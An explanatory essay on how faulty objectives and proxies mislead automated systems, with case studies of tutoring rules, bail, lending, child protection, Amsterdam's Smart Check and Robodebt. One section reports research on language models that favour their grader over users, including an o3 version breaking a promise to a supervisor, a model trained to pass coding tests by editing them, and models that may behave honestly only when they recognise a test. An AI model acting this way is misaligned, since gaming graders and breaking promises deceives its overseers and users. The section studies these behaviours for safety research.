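This all-or-nothing result depends on the tasks being perfect substitutes. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a more general formula. For a worker who doesn't mind risk and does some of both tasks, it becomes:

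best bonus rate = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is how quickly one task gets harder as the worker does more of the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker does more of it. Suppose B₁ is 10 and B₂ is 8. If C₁₂/C₂₂ is 1, the best bonus rate is 2. If it is 0.5, the best rate is 6. If the tasks make each other easier, as when preparing a grammar lesson also helps a teacher prepare an essay class, the ratio is negative. At −0.5, the best rate is 14, which is more than the extra effort on the measured task is worth by itself.

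An employer can also divide the tasks between people. One teacher could teach basic skills and earn a bonus for test results, while another teaches writing on a fixed salary.

### Objectives that leave something out

A contractor on a fixed fee may still do careful work out of pride, but software has no such motive, so only constraints protect an attribute that its objective omits. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when an objective includes only some of the things people care about.

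One of their examples is a website that recommends content. Its designers value the sum of four things: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Screen space and users' attention are limited, which is modelled by requiring the squares of the four amounts to add up to no more than 100. The objective includes only revenue and engagement, because diversity and well-being are harder to measure. Suppose the site starts with plenty of diversity and well-being.

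| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | Total value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 6.5 | 6.5 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 13 | 18.6 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimisation helps the site at first, then leaves it worse off than before. A manager who watched only the objective would see improvement throughout.

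Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version. They assume that people want more of every attribute, that increasing any attribute uses up a shared and limited resource, and that software increases a fixed objective as far as possible. They also assume that the set of feasible states worth at least u is compact, meaning closed and bounded, for every level of value u. Under these assumptions, optimisation eventually reduces the world's value below any given level, as long as some attribute omitted from the objective can fall far enough.

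The last proviso matters a great deal. On the website, diversity can't fall below zero, so the total never drops below 14.1. The damage also depends on what the software controls. The tutoring district's software only distributes 100 places, and a poor objective will give some of them to the wrong pupils. If the same objective also set the schools' budgets, the software could close the libraries to pay for exam preparation.

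Two remedies follow from the model. The first is to have the software leave every omitted attribute unchanged, so that any gain in a suitably written objective is a real gain. This is hard because somebody has to know what the omitted attributes are. The second is to revise the objective at intervals so that it covers the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use. At the start, these are revenue and engagement, so the website's objective was the right one for a while. Once all four attributes reach 5, they are equally valuable at the margin and the site should stop optimising. The second remedy is guaranteed to work only if the software wastes none of the resources it takes from omitted attributes and changes the attributes slowly compared with the time between revisions.

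An objective that includes too much can be as damaging as one that leaves something out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even a small reward for a step towards a goal can lead to severe failure. For example, a job centre might give its advisers 20 points when a client finds work and 1 point for each week a client spends in training. If finding a client a job takes 30 weeks without training, the adviser averages two thirds of a point a week, which is less than training earns. An adviser who wants the most points will therefore keep clients in training indefinitely.

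### Thresholds and gradual scores

Sometimes people corrupt a measure outright. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving her geography pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating. More often, people make small, legal adjustments, and how the rule is designed affects who makes them.

Suppose the district offers a free tutor, worth $2,000 to a family, to every family that earns less than $40,000. A parent who expects to earn $40,500 can turn down $501 of overtime and come out about $1,500 ahead. Anyone who expects to earn between $40,000 and just under $42,000 can also gain by earning less. The district will therefore find unusually many families just under $40,000 and unusually few just over it, a pattern economists call bunching. If the line is a minimum, people bunch just above it. A school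 that the state judges by how many pupils score at least 60 has a strong reason to coach pupils who score 57, but no reason to help a pupil improve from 20 to 40.

Now suppose the district replaces the rule with a voucher worth $2,000 to a family earning $20,000, which shrinks by 5 cents for each extra dollar and reaches zero at $60,000. Turning down $501 of overtime now adds only about $25 to a family's voucher, so hardly anyone would do it. But a family that hides cash earnings keeps the money, and across most of that range, hiding $1,000 adds $50 to the voucher. The gradual scale therefore gives many more families a reason to cheat than the threshold does, but each has much less to gain. If cheating takes much effort or carries a real risk, the gradual scale will probably lead to less of it.

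However, the threshold makes cheating easier to detect. If 90 families report incomes between $39,000 and $40,000 and only 20 report between $40,000 and $41,000, an auditor knows to check the families just below $40,000. If every family understates its income slightly, no such gap appears.

A ranking with a fixed number of places has a cut-off, but families don't know in advance where it will fall, so they can't aim to score just above it. They may instead compete to add points. If every family gains one point, the cut-off also rises by one point and the same pupils get tutors, so the effort is wasted.

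People can also influence a ranking by deciding who enters it. Manheim and Garrabrant describe someone who knows the agency's measure and selects before the agency does. If schools nominate pupils and the district tutors the nominees with the highest risk scores, a head who wants a quieter classroom can nominate disruptive pupils with high scores. The district's ranking would then serve the head's aim, even if every score were accurate.

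### Models that side with the grader

Some software also adapts to how it is scored. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions, a grader scores the results, and training makes high-scoring actions more common. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) describes nine deliberate faults in such scores. In a traffic simulation, for example, a score could give commuting time the wrong weight relative to acceleration, use the wrong measure of congestion, or cover too few roads. The researchers trained programs on the faulty scores and judged the programs by the true ones. In some cases, the true score dropped suddenly once the programs became more capable, so a fault that did little harm in a weak program could become serious in a stronger one.

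Because a language model's training texts contain information about graders, the model might learn to do whatever it expects the grader to reward, rather than what its developers want. Its behaviour would be the same in either case as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) artificially created conflicts between what a grader prefers and what users prefer. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that its grader preferred one style of computer code and users preferred another, and the other copy learned the reverse. If each copy then wrote code in the style its grader preferred, the model was following the grader's preference over the users'. The documents had to mention both parties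 because a model that learned only the grader's preference might reasonably assume that users shared it.

They first tried the method on three models that they had trained to please a grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It gave the expected answer in most comparisons, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tests. They then applied it to four successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The tendency to side with the grader grew over the run. The models' choices changed much less in conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, so the later versions weren't simply more suggestible.

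A second experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, then faced a task it could finish only by using that tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the opposite.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
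| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had already broken the promise at nearly the 87 percent rate before it was given any of the documents, so most of the difference came from the documents about a grader that rewards honesty. A model like this could pass an honesty test because it expects the test to reward honesty, and still break promises elsewhere.

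Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen a model's tendency to shift towards its grader's preferences. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that learned to pass coding tests by editing them. On one feature of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for the cheating version. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

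The o3 results come from one training run and mostly from short tasks, so they may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports trying the same method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and not finding the effect. Reinforcement learning evidently doesn't always make a model side with its grader, although a single attempt can't establish why the results differed.

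Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could help test explanations that so far rest mostly on argument. One hypothesis, which *Physics of RL* draws from a toy model, is that more varied training makes a model more likely to seek reward. Suppose training consists of 10,000 attempts. If they all involve one kind of task, a habit suited to that task can earn reward in every attempt. If they are spread equally across 100 kinds of task, a habit suited to one kind can earn reward in only 100 attempts, while working out what the grader checks can earn reward in all 10,000.

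This matters for an agency that uses a language model to read case files, because the model's good results in an official trial may depend on it recognising that it is being tested. It doesn't apply to a simple model that predicts repeated years, which has no information about who checks it.

### When optimising a proxy does little harm

Light selection is fairly safe. With the bell-curve errors described earlier, if a district tutors the half of its pupils who rank highest on the proxy, their mean true value is only 0.23 below that of a perfect choice. A closer proxy also helps. If its correlation with the true value is 0.95 instead of 0.71, the top 10 percent on the proxy have a mean true value of 1.67, against a possible 1.75.

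An agency that has very few places can still select lightly by adding a lottery. In the example of the clerical mistakes, the agency had 100 places for 10,000 people, and choosing the 100 with the highest scores gave a mean true value of 0. Drawing lots among the 1,000 with the highest scores would raise the mean to 1.62. But with bell-curve errors, the same lottery would reduce the mean from 1.88 to 1.24, a large loss for an agency with no reason to suspect very large errors. Checking the top 100 files by hand might sacrifice less and would catch clerical mistakes, though not a fault that affects every file.

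Revising the proxy can keep it useful for longer. The American lung committee, for example, raised the points for type O patients within seven months of introducing its score. Revision works less well when people adapt to the formula, because they can study the new one too. It also requires someone to keep measuring what the formula leaves out. The website's manager watched only revenue and engagement, so he or she would have had no reason to change anything.

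## Why specification errors stay hidden after deployment

After a year with the tutoring model, the district will have new records for 1,000 pupils. Such records often don't reveal a badly chosen target, because the system influences which outcomes the district records and the district checks its results against the same target.

### Grading a system on its own target

Suppose 100 pupils are going to repeat the year, 150 can barely read, and 60 belong to both groups. A model that picks exactly the 100 future repeaters scores perfectly on its target but finds only 40 percent of the pupils who can barely read. The district's annual report would show only the perfect score, because the district's database doesn't record reading ability. Giving a reading test to a random sample of pupils, including some the model didn't pick, would reveal the difference.

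A high score also doesn't show that the system helps anyone. Perdomo and colleagues studied Wisconsin's dropout warnings using nearly a decade of data, in what they describe as the first large-scale evaluation. According to Liu and colleagues, developers test most such models for accuracy, but nobody is accountable for whether the models improve people's lives.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

A court learns whether a defendant would reoffend before trial only if a judge releases that defendant. Researchers call the resulting gaps in the data "selective labels", because the decisions determine which outcomes are missing.

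Suppose 200 defendants look identical in the court's database. Half have relatives in the courtroom, which the judges notice but no clerk records.

| Defendants | Number | Released | Reoffended after release | Would reoffend if all were released |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relatives present | 100 | 90 | 9 | 10 |
| No relatives present | 100 | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| All | 200 | 100 | 14 | 60 |

In the records, 14 of the 100 released defendants reoffended, so a model gives all 200 defendants a risk of 14 percent. The true average is 30 percent. Testing the model on other past cases wouldn't reveal the error, because those records also cover only defendants whom judges chose to release.

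If the court then releases everyone with a predicted risk below 20 percent, it will expect 28 of the 200 to reoffend, but 60 will. This reveals that the model underestimated their risk, but an overestimate may stay hidden. Suppose judges had released only 4 of 50 people charged with some unusual offence, and 2 of the 4 reoffended. The model gives that group a risk of 50 percent, and the court detains them all. If their true risk is 15 percent, the court will never find out, because it no longer releases any of them.

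Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues dealt with this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of bail in New York City. Judges there hear similar cases, but some release more people than others. Outcomes for the defendants whom only lenient judges release therefore give some idea of what would happen if strict judges released more people. The method can't help with defendants whom every judge detains.

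An agency can also make some decisions at random. A tax authority can audit people this way, though a court could hardly detain them by lot. Procedurally Taxing's *Racial Disparities in IRS Audits* describes how researchers used random audits, rather than audits selected by the tax authority's software, to model the risk that a tax return is incorrect. Random audits cost money and inconvenience honest people, but they include taxpayers the software would not have selected.

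### Predictions that change what they predict

Sometimes the outcome is recorded, but the prediction has changed it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the predicted outcome. In one of its examples, a bank expects a borrower to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Developers normally judge a model by its average loss on a fixed population. If the model changes the population, they need to judge it by its performative risk:

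PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z is drawn from D(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, Z for a person's data and outcome, and ℓ for the loss. D(θ) is the population that results when the bank uses the model with those weights. Changing θ therefore changes both the predictions and the outcomes the bank compares them with.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the idea with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic applies to a hypothetical lender with two equally large groups of customers. At a standard interest rate, 70 percent of the riskier group and 30 percent of the safer group default. The lender charges more to people whose predicted risk is above 50 percent and less to people below it. For every 10 percentage points a prediction is above or below 50 percent, the actual default rate rises or falls by 2 points.

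The first model, trained on loans at the standard rate, predicts that 70 percent of the riskier group will default. That is 20 points above 50, so the higher interest rate adds 4 points, and 74 percent default. When the lender retrains the model on these results, it predicts 74 percent. The interest rate now adds 4.8 points to the original 70, and 74.8 percent default.

| Riskier group | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate |
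| --- | --- | --- |
| First round | 70% | 74% |
| Second round | 74% | 74.8% |
| After many rounds | 75% | 75% |

The last row is what Perdomo and colleagues call performatively stable, because retraining returns the same model. The lender's predictions are now exactly right on average, but 5 in every 100 people in the riskier group default only because of the interest rate. To discover this, the lender would have to offer the standard rate to a random few of them. (Retraining doesn't always settle down like this. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if the loss has a suitable shape and small changes to the model have only small effects on the population.)

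Minimising performative risk wouldn't help these borrowers either. In this example, the model with the lowest performative risk predicts an 83 percent default rate for the riskier group, which raises the group's actual rate to about 77 percent. The prediction is too high, but it widens the gap between the two groups' default rates, and that makes individual outcomes easier to predict.

It is reasonable to assume by default that a score that determines how people are treated is performative, meaning that it influences the outcome it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes all model predictions about people as performative, which is too broad because a score that caseworkers ignore has no effect.

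A medical prediction model can harm patients and, as a result, appear to perform better. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) describe a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to dying cancer patients because of the side effects. The hospital reserves the treatment for the patients it expects to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients it helps most.

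In a hypothetical example, half the patients have slow tumours and half have fast ones. When the hospital treats everyone, 60 percent of patients with slow tumours and 40 percent of those with fast ones survive for six months. Without radiotherapy, survival with a fast tumour drops to 20 percent. The model's accuracy, measured as how often it ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, counting ties as half, rises from 60 percent under the old policy to 71 percent under the new one.

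If tutoring helps the pupils a model flagged, the model appears to have been wrong about them. van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore object to the common advice to monitor a model's accuracy and update the model when accuracy falls. They show that a rise or fall in accuracy can be good or bad, depending on which patients a hospital treated before deployment and which it treats now. They also prove, for a simple case, that a model is useless for decisions if its predicted probabilities match the observed rates both before and after deployment, because using it has not changed anyone's chances.

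### Groups inside an average

A system can do well on average and badly for a group that nobody counts separately. The US Internal Revenue Service doesn't record taxpayers' race or use it to select audits. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, estimate that it nevertheless audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. They give a range because they also lacked data on race. Leaving race out of the records keeps an agency from using it directly, but also from noticing such a gap.

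A gap in audit rates between groups may reflect differences in how often their tax returns are wrong, rather than a specification error. Random audits help distinguish these explanations because they provide evidence of each group's errors regardless of whom the IRS already suspected.

### Changing populations and changing labels

A model can also become wrong because the people or the records change, which researchers call drift. Suppose the district starts letting pupils who fail one course retake the exam in August. The number who repeat the year falls from 120 to 80, although nobody has learned more. The engineers notice that the model now predicts too many failures, and they correct this by retraining it on the new records. The 40 pupils who now pass in August may need a tutor as much as ever, but the retrained model counts them as successes. Giving the same reading test every year would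 show that the pupils hadn't improved.

*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, a 2024 paper, is about detecting drift caused by a model's own predictions. Retraining is a sensible response to a change in the outside world, but it can entrench a change that the model caused, as it did for the lender.

Moving a model to a new place can have the same effect as the passage of time. Liu and colleagues give the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which many American hospitals use to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In an outside evaluation, the model missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18 percent of all patients. The evaluation doesn't establish how much of this poor performance came from differences between hospitals, but a hospital relying on the vendor's figures would have had little warning of it.

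Similarly, tests before launch can fail because they contain the designers' assumptions. The faulty simulation of lung transplants, for example, gave the same false reassurance about every version of the score, so comparing more versions in that simulation could not have exposed the error.

### A child-protection tool judged by hospital records

Even when outcomes improve greatly after a system is deployed, it can be unclear whether the system caused the improvement. New Jersey voted in 2017 to replace judges' discretion over bail with an algorithmic risk assessment, and pretrial detention has since fallen by 67 percent. Liu and colleagues warn that the effects of such tools are hard to separate from those of wider reforms to prosecution. A randomised trial avoids this difficulty, and it is most informative if it measures an outcome that the system wasn't built to predict.

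*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports such a trial in a large Colorado county. It covered 4,681 children reported to the child protection agency between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate, and they investigated about 30 percent of them.

The tool scored each child from 1 to 20 for the risk that the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. Its developers chose this target because placement was one of the more reliable signs of serious danger in the agency's records. But placement is also the agency's own decision, so a model could predict it well partly by learning the agency's habits. The developers used about 500,000 records of reported children from 2010 to 2014, and those habits could have changed in the six years before the trial.

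Teams could see the scores of randomly selected households, and a household's scores stayed visible or hidden if someone reported it again. Workers could disregard the scores, but their notes mention the scores in at least 73 percent of the cases where they were available. Grimon and Mills then followed the children in statewide hospital records, which the developers had not had. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least this large if the tool had no effect.

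| Outcome | Average per child without the tool | Change with the tool | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Urgent admissions | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Admissions with an injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Visits related to drugs or alcohol | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Visits with confirmed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |
| Combined index of harm | 0 | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |

This evidence is encouraging but moderate. All six outcomes in the index fell. Grimon and Mills had chosen those outcomes in advance, but had not specified how to combine them. Their most striking result, a 60 percent fall in the share of children in the worst 1 percent for harm, also wasn't in the original plan.

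In the agency's own records, however, Grimon and Mills found no significant change in foster care placements or repeat reports. The trial was too small to settle whether placements changed, since it had only about a 20 percent chance of detecting a 15 percent change. Still, anyone who evaluated the tool on its own target would have found no benefit.

Checking whether workers followed the scores would have been just as misleading, because the workers didn't investigate high-scoring children more often than before. They seem to have used the scores as a summary of each family's history and spent more of the discussion on what had changed. With the tool, investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited, up from 6 percent. The children whom teams decided not to investigate also came to less harm afterwards, which suggests the teams had become better at recognising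 who was safe.

Evaluations can also contain hidden errors. Earlier versions of the study reported a highly significant result for differences between groups of children, but that result came from the way a statistics program handled variables with the same name. In the corrected analysis, the gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income still shrink by half or more, but chance could explain the reductions. Only about 170 of the children were Black.

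### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to find the faults in its welfare model before relying on it. The model, Smart Check, was meant to take over from caseworkers in choosing which applications to investigate. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of those investigations, and avoid bias. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes many precautions. The model used 15 characteristics and a method that lets people see how each one affects the score. It left out gender, nationality and age, and the city consulted privacy officials, academics and the firm Deloitte.

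Amsterdam trained its welfare fraud algorithm on data from 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes that more than half of these were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 percent of the people they dealt with. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

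In 2022 the city ran the model on recent applications and had investigators recheck those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The original model's results depended on how the city measured them.

| Share of applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
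| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the last measure, the model was harder on Dutch applicants. The city chose the second measure because it wanted each group to bear an equal share of needless investigations. It then reweighted the training cases so that an application with errors counted less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and more if the applicant had a Western one. It did the opposite for applications without errors. The gap almost vanished on the test data. In internal tests, the model was also 20 percent more accurate than the caseworkers. The city listed "equivalence" as an advantage of the new approach in its entry on overheid.nl, the Dutch government's register of algorithms.

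The live pilot in 2023 covered nearly 1,600 applications. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model now wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off was too low, which the city could easily have fixed, but has no simple explanation for why the bias reversed. Chance may have played a part, since only some of the 1,600 applicants were wrongly flagged.

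According to the city's more favourable account on openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and the test for bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, which made a direct comparison impossible, although Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing the same applications. Randomly assigning applications to the model or to caseworkers would have made the two easier to compare. The accounts agree that the city couldn't rule out discrimination, and in November 2023 the official in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project. It had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

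Even this careful testing missed a group, because the city had never checked parents separately. Lighthouse Reports found that the model wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that the new weights had widened the gap. The city had also measured its caseworkers' errors as a benchmark for the model, and found that the caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. After the pilot, it went back to relying on caseworkers.

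### Appeals and rules

People affected by a system sometimes notice a fault before its designers do. A council of benefit recipients and their representatives objected to Smart Check in March 2022, more than a year before the pilot ended, and the city removed age from the model in response. But people can appeal individual decisions only if they know about them, and they need a reason to do so. In the Colorado county, families whom the agency doesn't investigate often never learn that anyone reported them, and a neglected child is unlikely to request an investigation. People who wrongly benefit don't usually appeal either, so appeals give a biased sample of a system's errors.

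A written rule makes appeals easier, because parents can prove with a tax return that the district misapplied its $40,000 income limit. A woman whom Smart Check wrongly flagged could have shown that her own application was correct, but she could not have known that the model wrongly flagged women more often than men.

When a district's income rule excludes a child who can barely read because the parents earn $41,000, the parents have no mistake to point to. The district applied its rule correctly, and it has no reason to find out what happens to the child. Amsterdam and Leiden once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as signs of risk. A mother given an extra investigation might have been treated exactly as the scorecard required, so checking her case for mistakes would not have exposed the harm to mothers in general.

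Some rules produce better evidence than a model does. Until 2007, Amsterdam's policy was to visit the home of every welfare applicant. This was intrusive, but it let the city observe people whom neither a caseworker nor a model would have flagged. The visits still missed people who were entitled to welfare but never applied. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to look for them.

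## Why known specification errors are left in place

Suppose the tutoring district tests every pupil's reading and learns that its model misses 90 of the 150 who can barely read. The district now knows it chose the wrong target, but someone still has to change it. The best-known theory of why people write faulty specifications explains little about why they leave known errors in place.

### Contracts with gaps

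*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the objective a designer gives to software with a contract between an employer and a worker. A complete contract would fix the worker's reward for every action in every circumstance. Hardly anyone writes one, because people can't foresee everything, drafting takes time, and courts can't verify some of the facts that matter. Sometimes people leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

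Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom fill them. Suppose a woman is paid for each box she carries across a room, and a vase is in her way. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks round it because she expects that if she broke it, she would pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that faulty objectives are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". The difficulty of listing contingencies doesn't prove that a complete objective is impossible to write, because a formula can cover cases that nobody listed. The district's sum of predicted benefits gives a number to every pupil, including one whose circumstances no board member imagined. But the number may be wrong, and nothing draws attention to it. A worker whose contract omits the vase can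 see that the question is open and ask, while a robot whose objective omits it carries on as if the vase had no value.

The work needed to cover every case also depends on how many cases there are. A committee can check how a lung score handles all four blood types, but a robot may encounter almost anything in a room.

Disagreement about values is a better argument that a correct objective is impossible. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that any coherent measure of social welfare requires a collective judgement about values, which will go against what some people want. If two board members want different pupils to have the last place, no formula, however long, will satisfy both. But their disagreement doesn't rule out a formula that correctly carries out an aim the board has voted for.

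An incomplete objective explains why the robot breaks the first vase, but not why nobody has corrected the objective by the tenth. Leaving a gap to fill later is reasonable only if somebody will have the authority, knowledge and motive to fill it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want software to predict what a community would condemn, as the woman with the boxes does. Language models can now do some of this because their training text includes a great deal about what people object to. A model given only pupils' marks and absences cannot, so the district's staff have to supply whatever its formula leaves out.

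### Who would have to make the repair

Correcting a specification error usually takes a benefit away from some people. Of the 100 pupils the district's model selects for tutoring, 60 can barely read, and the other 40 read adequately but are going to repeat the year. If the board switches to reading ability, those 40 will lose their tutors to 40 other pupils. Their parents will probably come to the next meeting to object, while the parents of the pupils who would gain may not know their children are affected. Similarly, the correction to the American lung score meant fewer transplants for patients with other blood types, and a longer time limit in the UK's liver score would probably mean fewer livers for older patients.

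The people who understand a fault may be unable to change the system. A hospital that buys a risk score may see which patients the score overlooks, but its licence may not allow it to retrain the model. The vendor can retrain the model but doesn't see those patients, and may have other customers who like the score as it is, so each can reasonably wait for the other to act.

Staff discretion once limited the harm from many bad rules. A counsellor who knew that a girl couldn't read could move her up the list, regardless of her points. If the district stops counsellors from doing this so that every school follows the same list, every error in the list takes effect. But a board that never hears about the counsellors' corrections will think that its rule works well. If a district let counsellors override the list and counted the reasons they gave, counsellors could still correct errors and the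 board would learn about them.

The law can also delay a correction. Public bodies generally have to treat like cases alike, so a district that corrects its formula in November has to explain why a pupil it refused in September would now get a tutor. It may have to reopen the September decisions, which gives it a reason to leave the formula alone until the following year. Waiting may be the fairest choice if the fault is small.

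### When the operator wants something else

All of this assumes that the operator would like to fix the fault. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, model what a regulator should do when some operators would not. They consider decisions that pick people from a pool, such as hiring. Society wants to maximise this total over all kinds of people:

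total = sum of ψ(g) × θ(g, w) × t(g, w) × P(g, w)

Here g is a person's group and w is the person's other characteristics. P is the share of the population with a given g and w, θ is the average outcome for those people, such as their productivity at work, and t is the chance that one of them is chosen. The weight ψ is how much society values good outcomes for group g. The number of people chosen can't exceed the number of places.

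Rambachan and colleagues first imagine that a public-spirited planner makes the decisions. Suppose two applicants have predicted outcomes of 0.60 and 0.50, and the planner gives the second applicant's disadvantaged group a weight of 1.3 and the first applicant's group a weight of 1. The second applicant then scores 0.65 to the first's 0.60 and gets the job. The planner's concern for equality affects the weight but not the prediction. They prove that this holds generally, even with biased data, as long as the data contain some useful information.

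Private employers are different because some of them dislike one group and will accept lower productivity to avoid hiring its members. Suppose an employer favours applicants who played lacrosse. Lacrosse players may work well in teams, or the employer may be using the sport to screen out applicants from poorer families. A regulator who can't tell which is true has to either ban the preference and risk excluding useful information, or allow it and risk permitting a pretext for discrimination.

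If employers use algorithms and must disclose the data, the training procedure and the decision rule, the regulator can find out what lacrosse actually predicts. The regulator can then make prejudiced and unprejudiced firms follow the same hiring rule, provided productivity depends on the same characteristics in both. The best policy in the model is therefore to require full disclosure and let firms use any characteristic that predicts the outcome, which reduces discrimination to zero.

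That conclusion needs strong assumptions. In the part of the model about regulation, people with the same characteristics are equally productive on average regardless of group, and the regulator's only aim is to end discrimination. Everyone also agrees on the outcome, and Rambachan and colleagues explicitly leave disagreement about it to later research.

The healthcare software that predicted costs may be a case of such disagreement. *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), a companion paper by the same economists, gives two possible explanations. The developers may have chosen cost because it was convenient, or cost may have been the right target for hospitals and insurers, who want to maximise profits, and the wrong one only for a society that cares about health. If the reason was convenience, offering the developers an equally convenient measure of illness should be enough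 to fix the problem. If it was profit, disclosing the target would give nobody a reason to change it, and a regulator would have to prescribe another target or change what hospitals are paid for.

The model also assumes that the regulator wants what society wants, but in Australia the government itself ran a faulty system and benefited from it.

### Robodebt

Australia's social security payments depend on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office holds yearly figures. From 2015 the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, used the yearly figures to look for people who had under-reported their earnings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the process. The software spread a person's annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the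 average was higher, the department asked the person to prove that the report was right, and demanded money from anyone who did not.

A hypothetical student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she claims benefits and truthfully reports no income. The software uses her average income over the year, which is $500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150, the software calculates that she was overpaid by $175 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed benefits. She is then sent a demand for $2,275, although she owes nothing.

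Average income was a proxy for fortnightly income. It works for someone with a steady salary, but an expert witness to the later inquiry explained on Austaxpolicy that it suits students particularly badly because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. Officials had used averaging before, but seldom, and usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence of regular income, according to the Attorney-General's Department's summary of the inquiry's report. The new scheme kept the formula but dropped most of those safeguards.

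Robodebt was a bureaucratic rule that a computer applied on a huge scale, without machine learning or optimisation. Its arithmetic was simple enough for anyone to check, and many people did. The table lists some of the warnings in the summary.

| Date | Warning | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, advised that averaged debts might not comply with it | Human Services removed the references to averaging from its proposal |
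| 2014 | Human Services found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from debts its staff calculated by hand | Work on the scheme continued |
| Mid-2015 | About 60% of people in a pilot didn't respond to the department | The written briefing did not go to the department's head |
| 2016 and January 2017 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned her managers and then the department's head | The head did not engage with her concerns |
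| March 2017 | A tribunal decided that averaging gave too little evidence for a debt and was unlawful | The department neither appealed nor stopped averaging |
| 2017 | The consultants PwC drafted a critical report | The department's head decided not to receive it |
| August 2018 | A law firm sent Social Services a draft advice on legality | Nobody finalised it |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging broke the law | The government announced in November that it would stop relying solely on averages |

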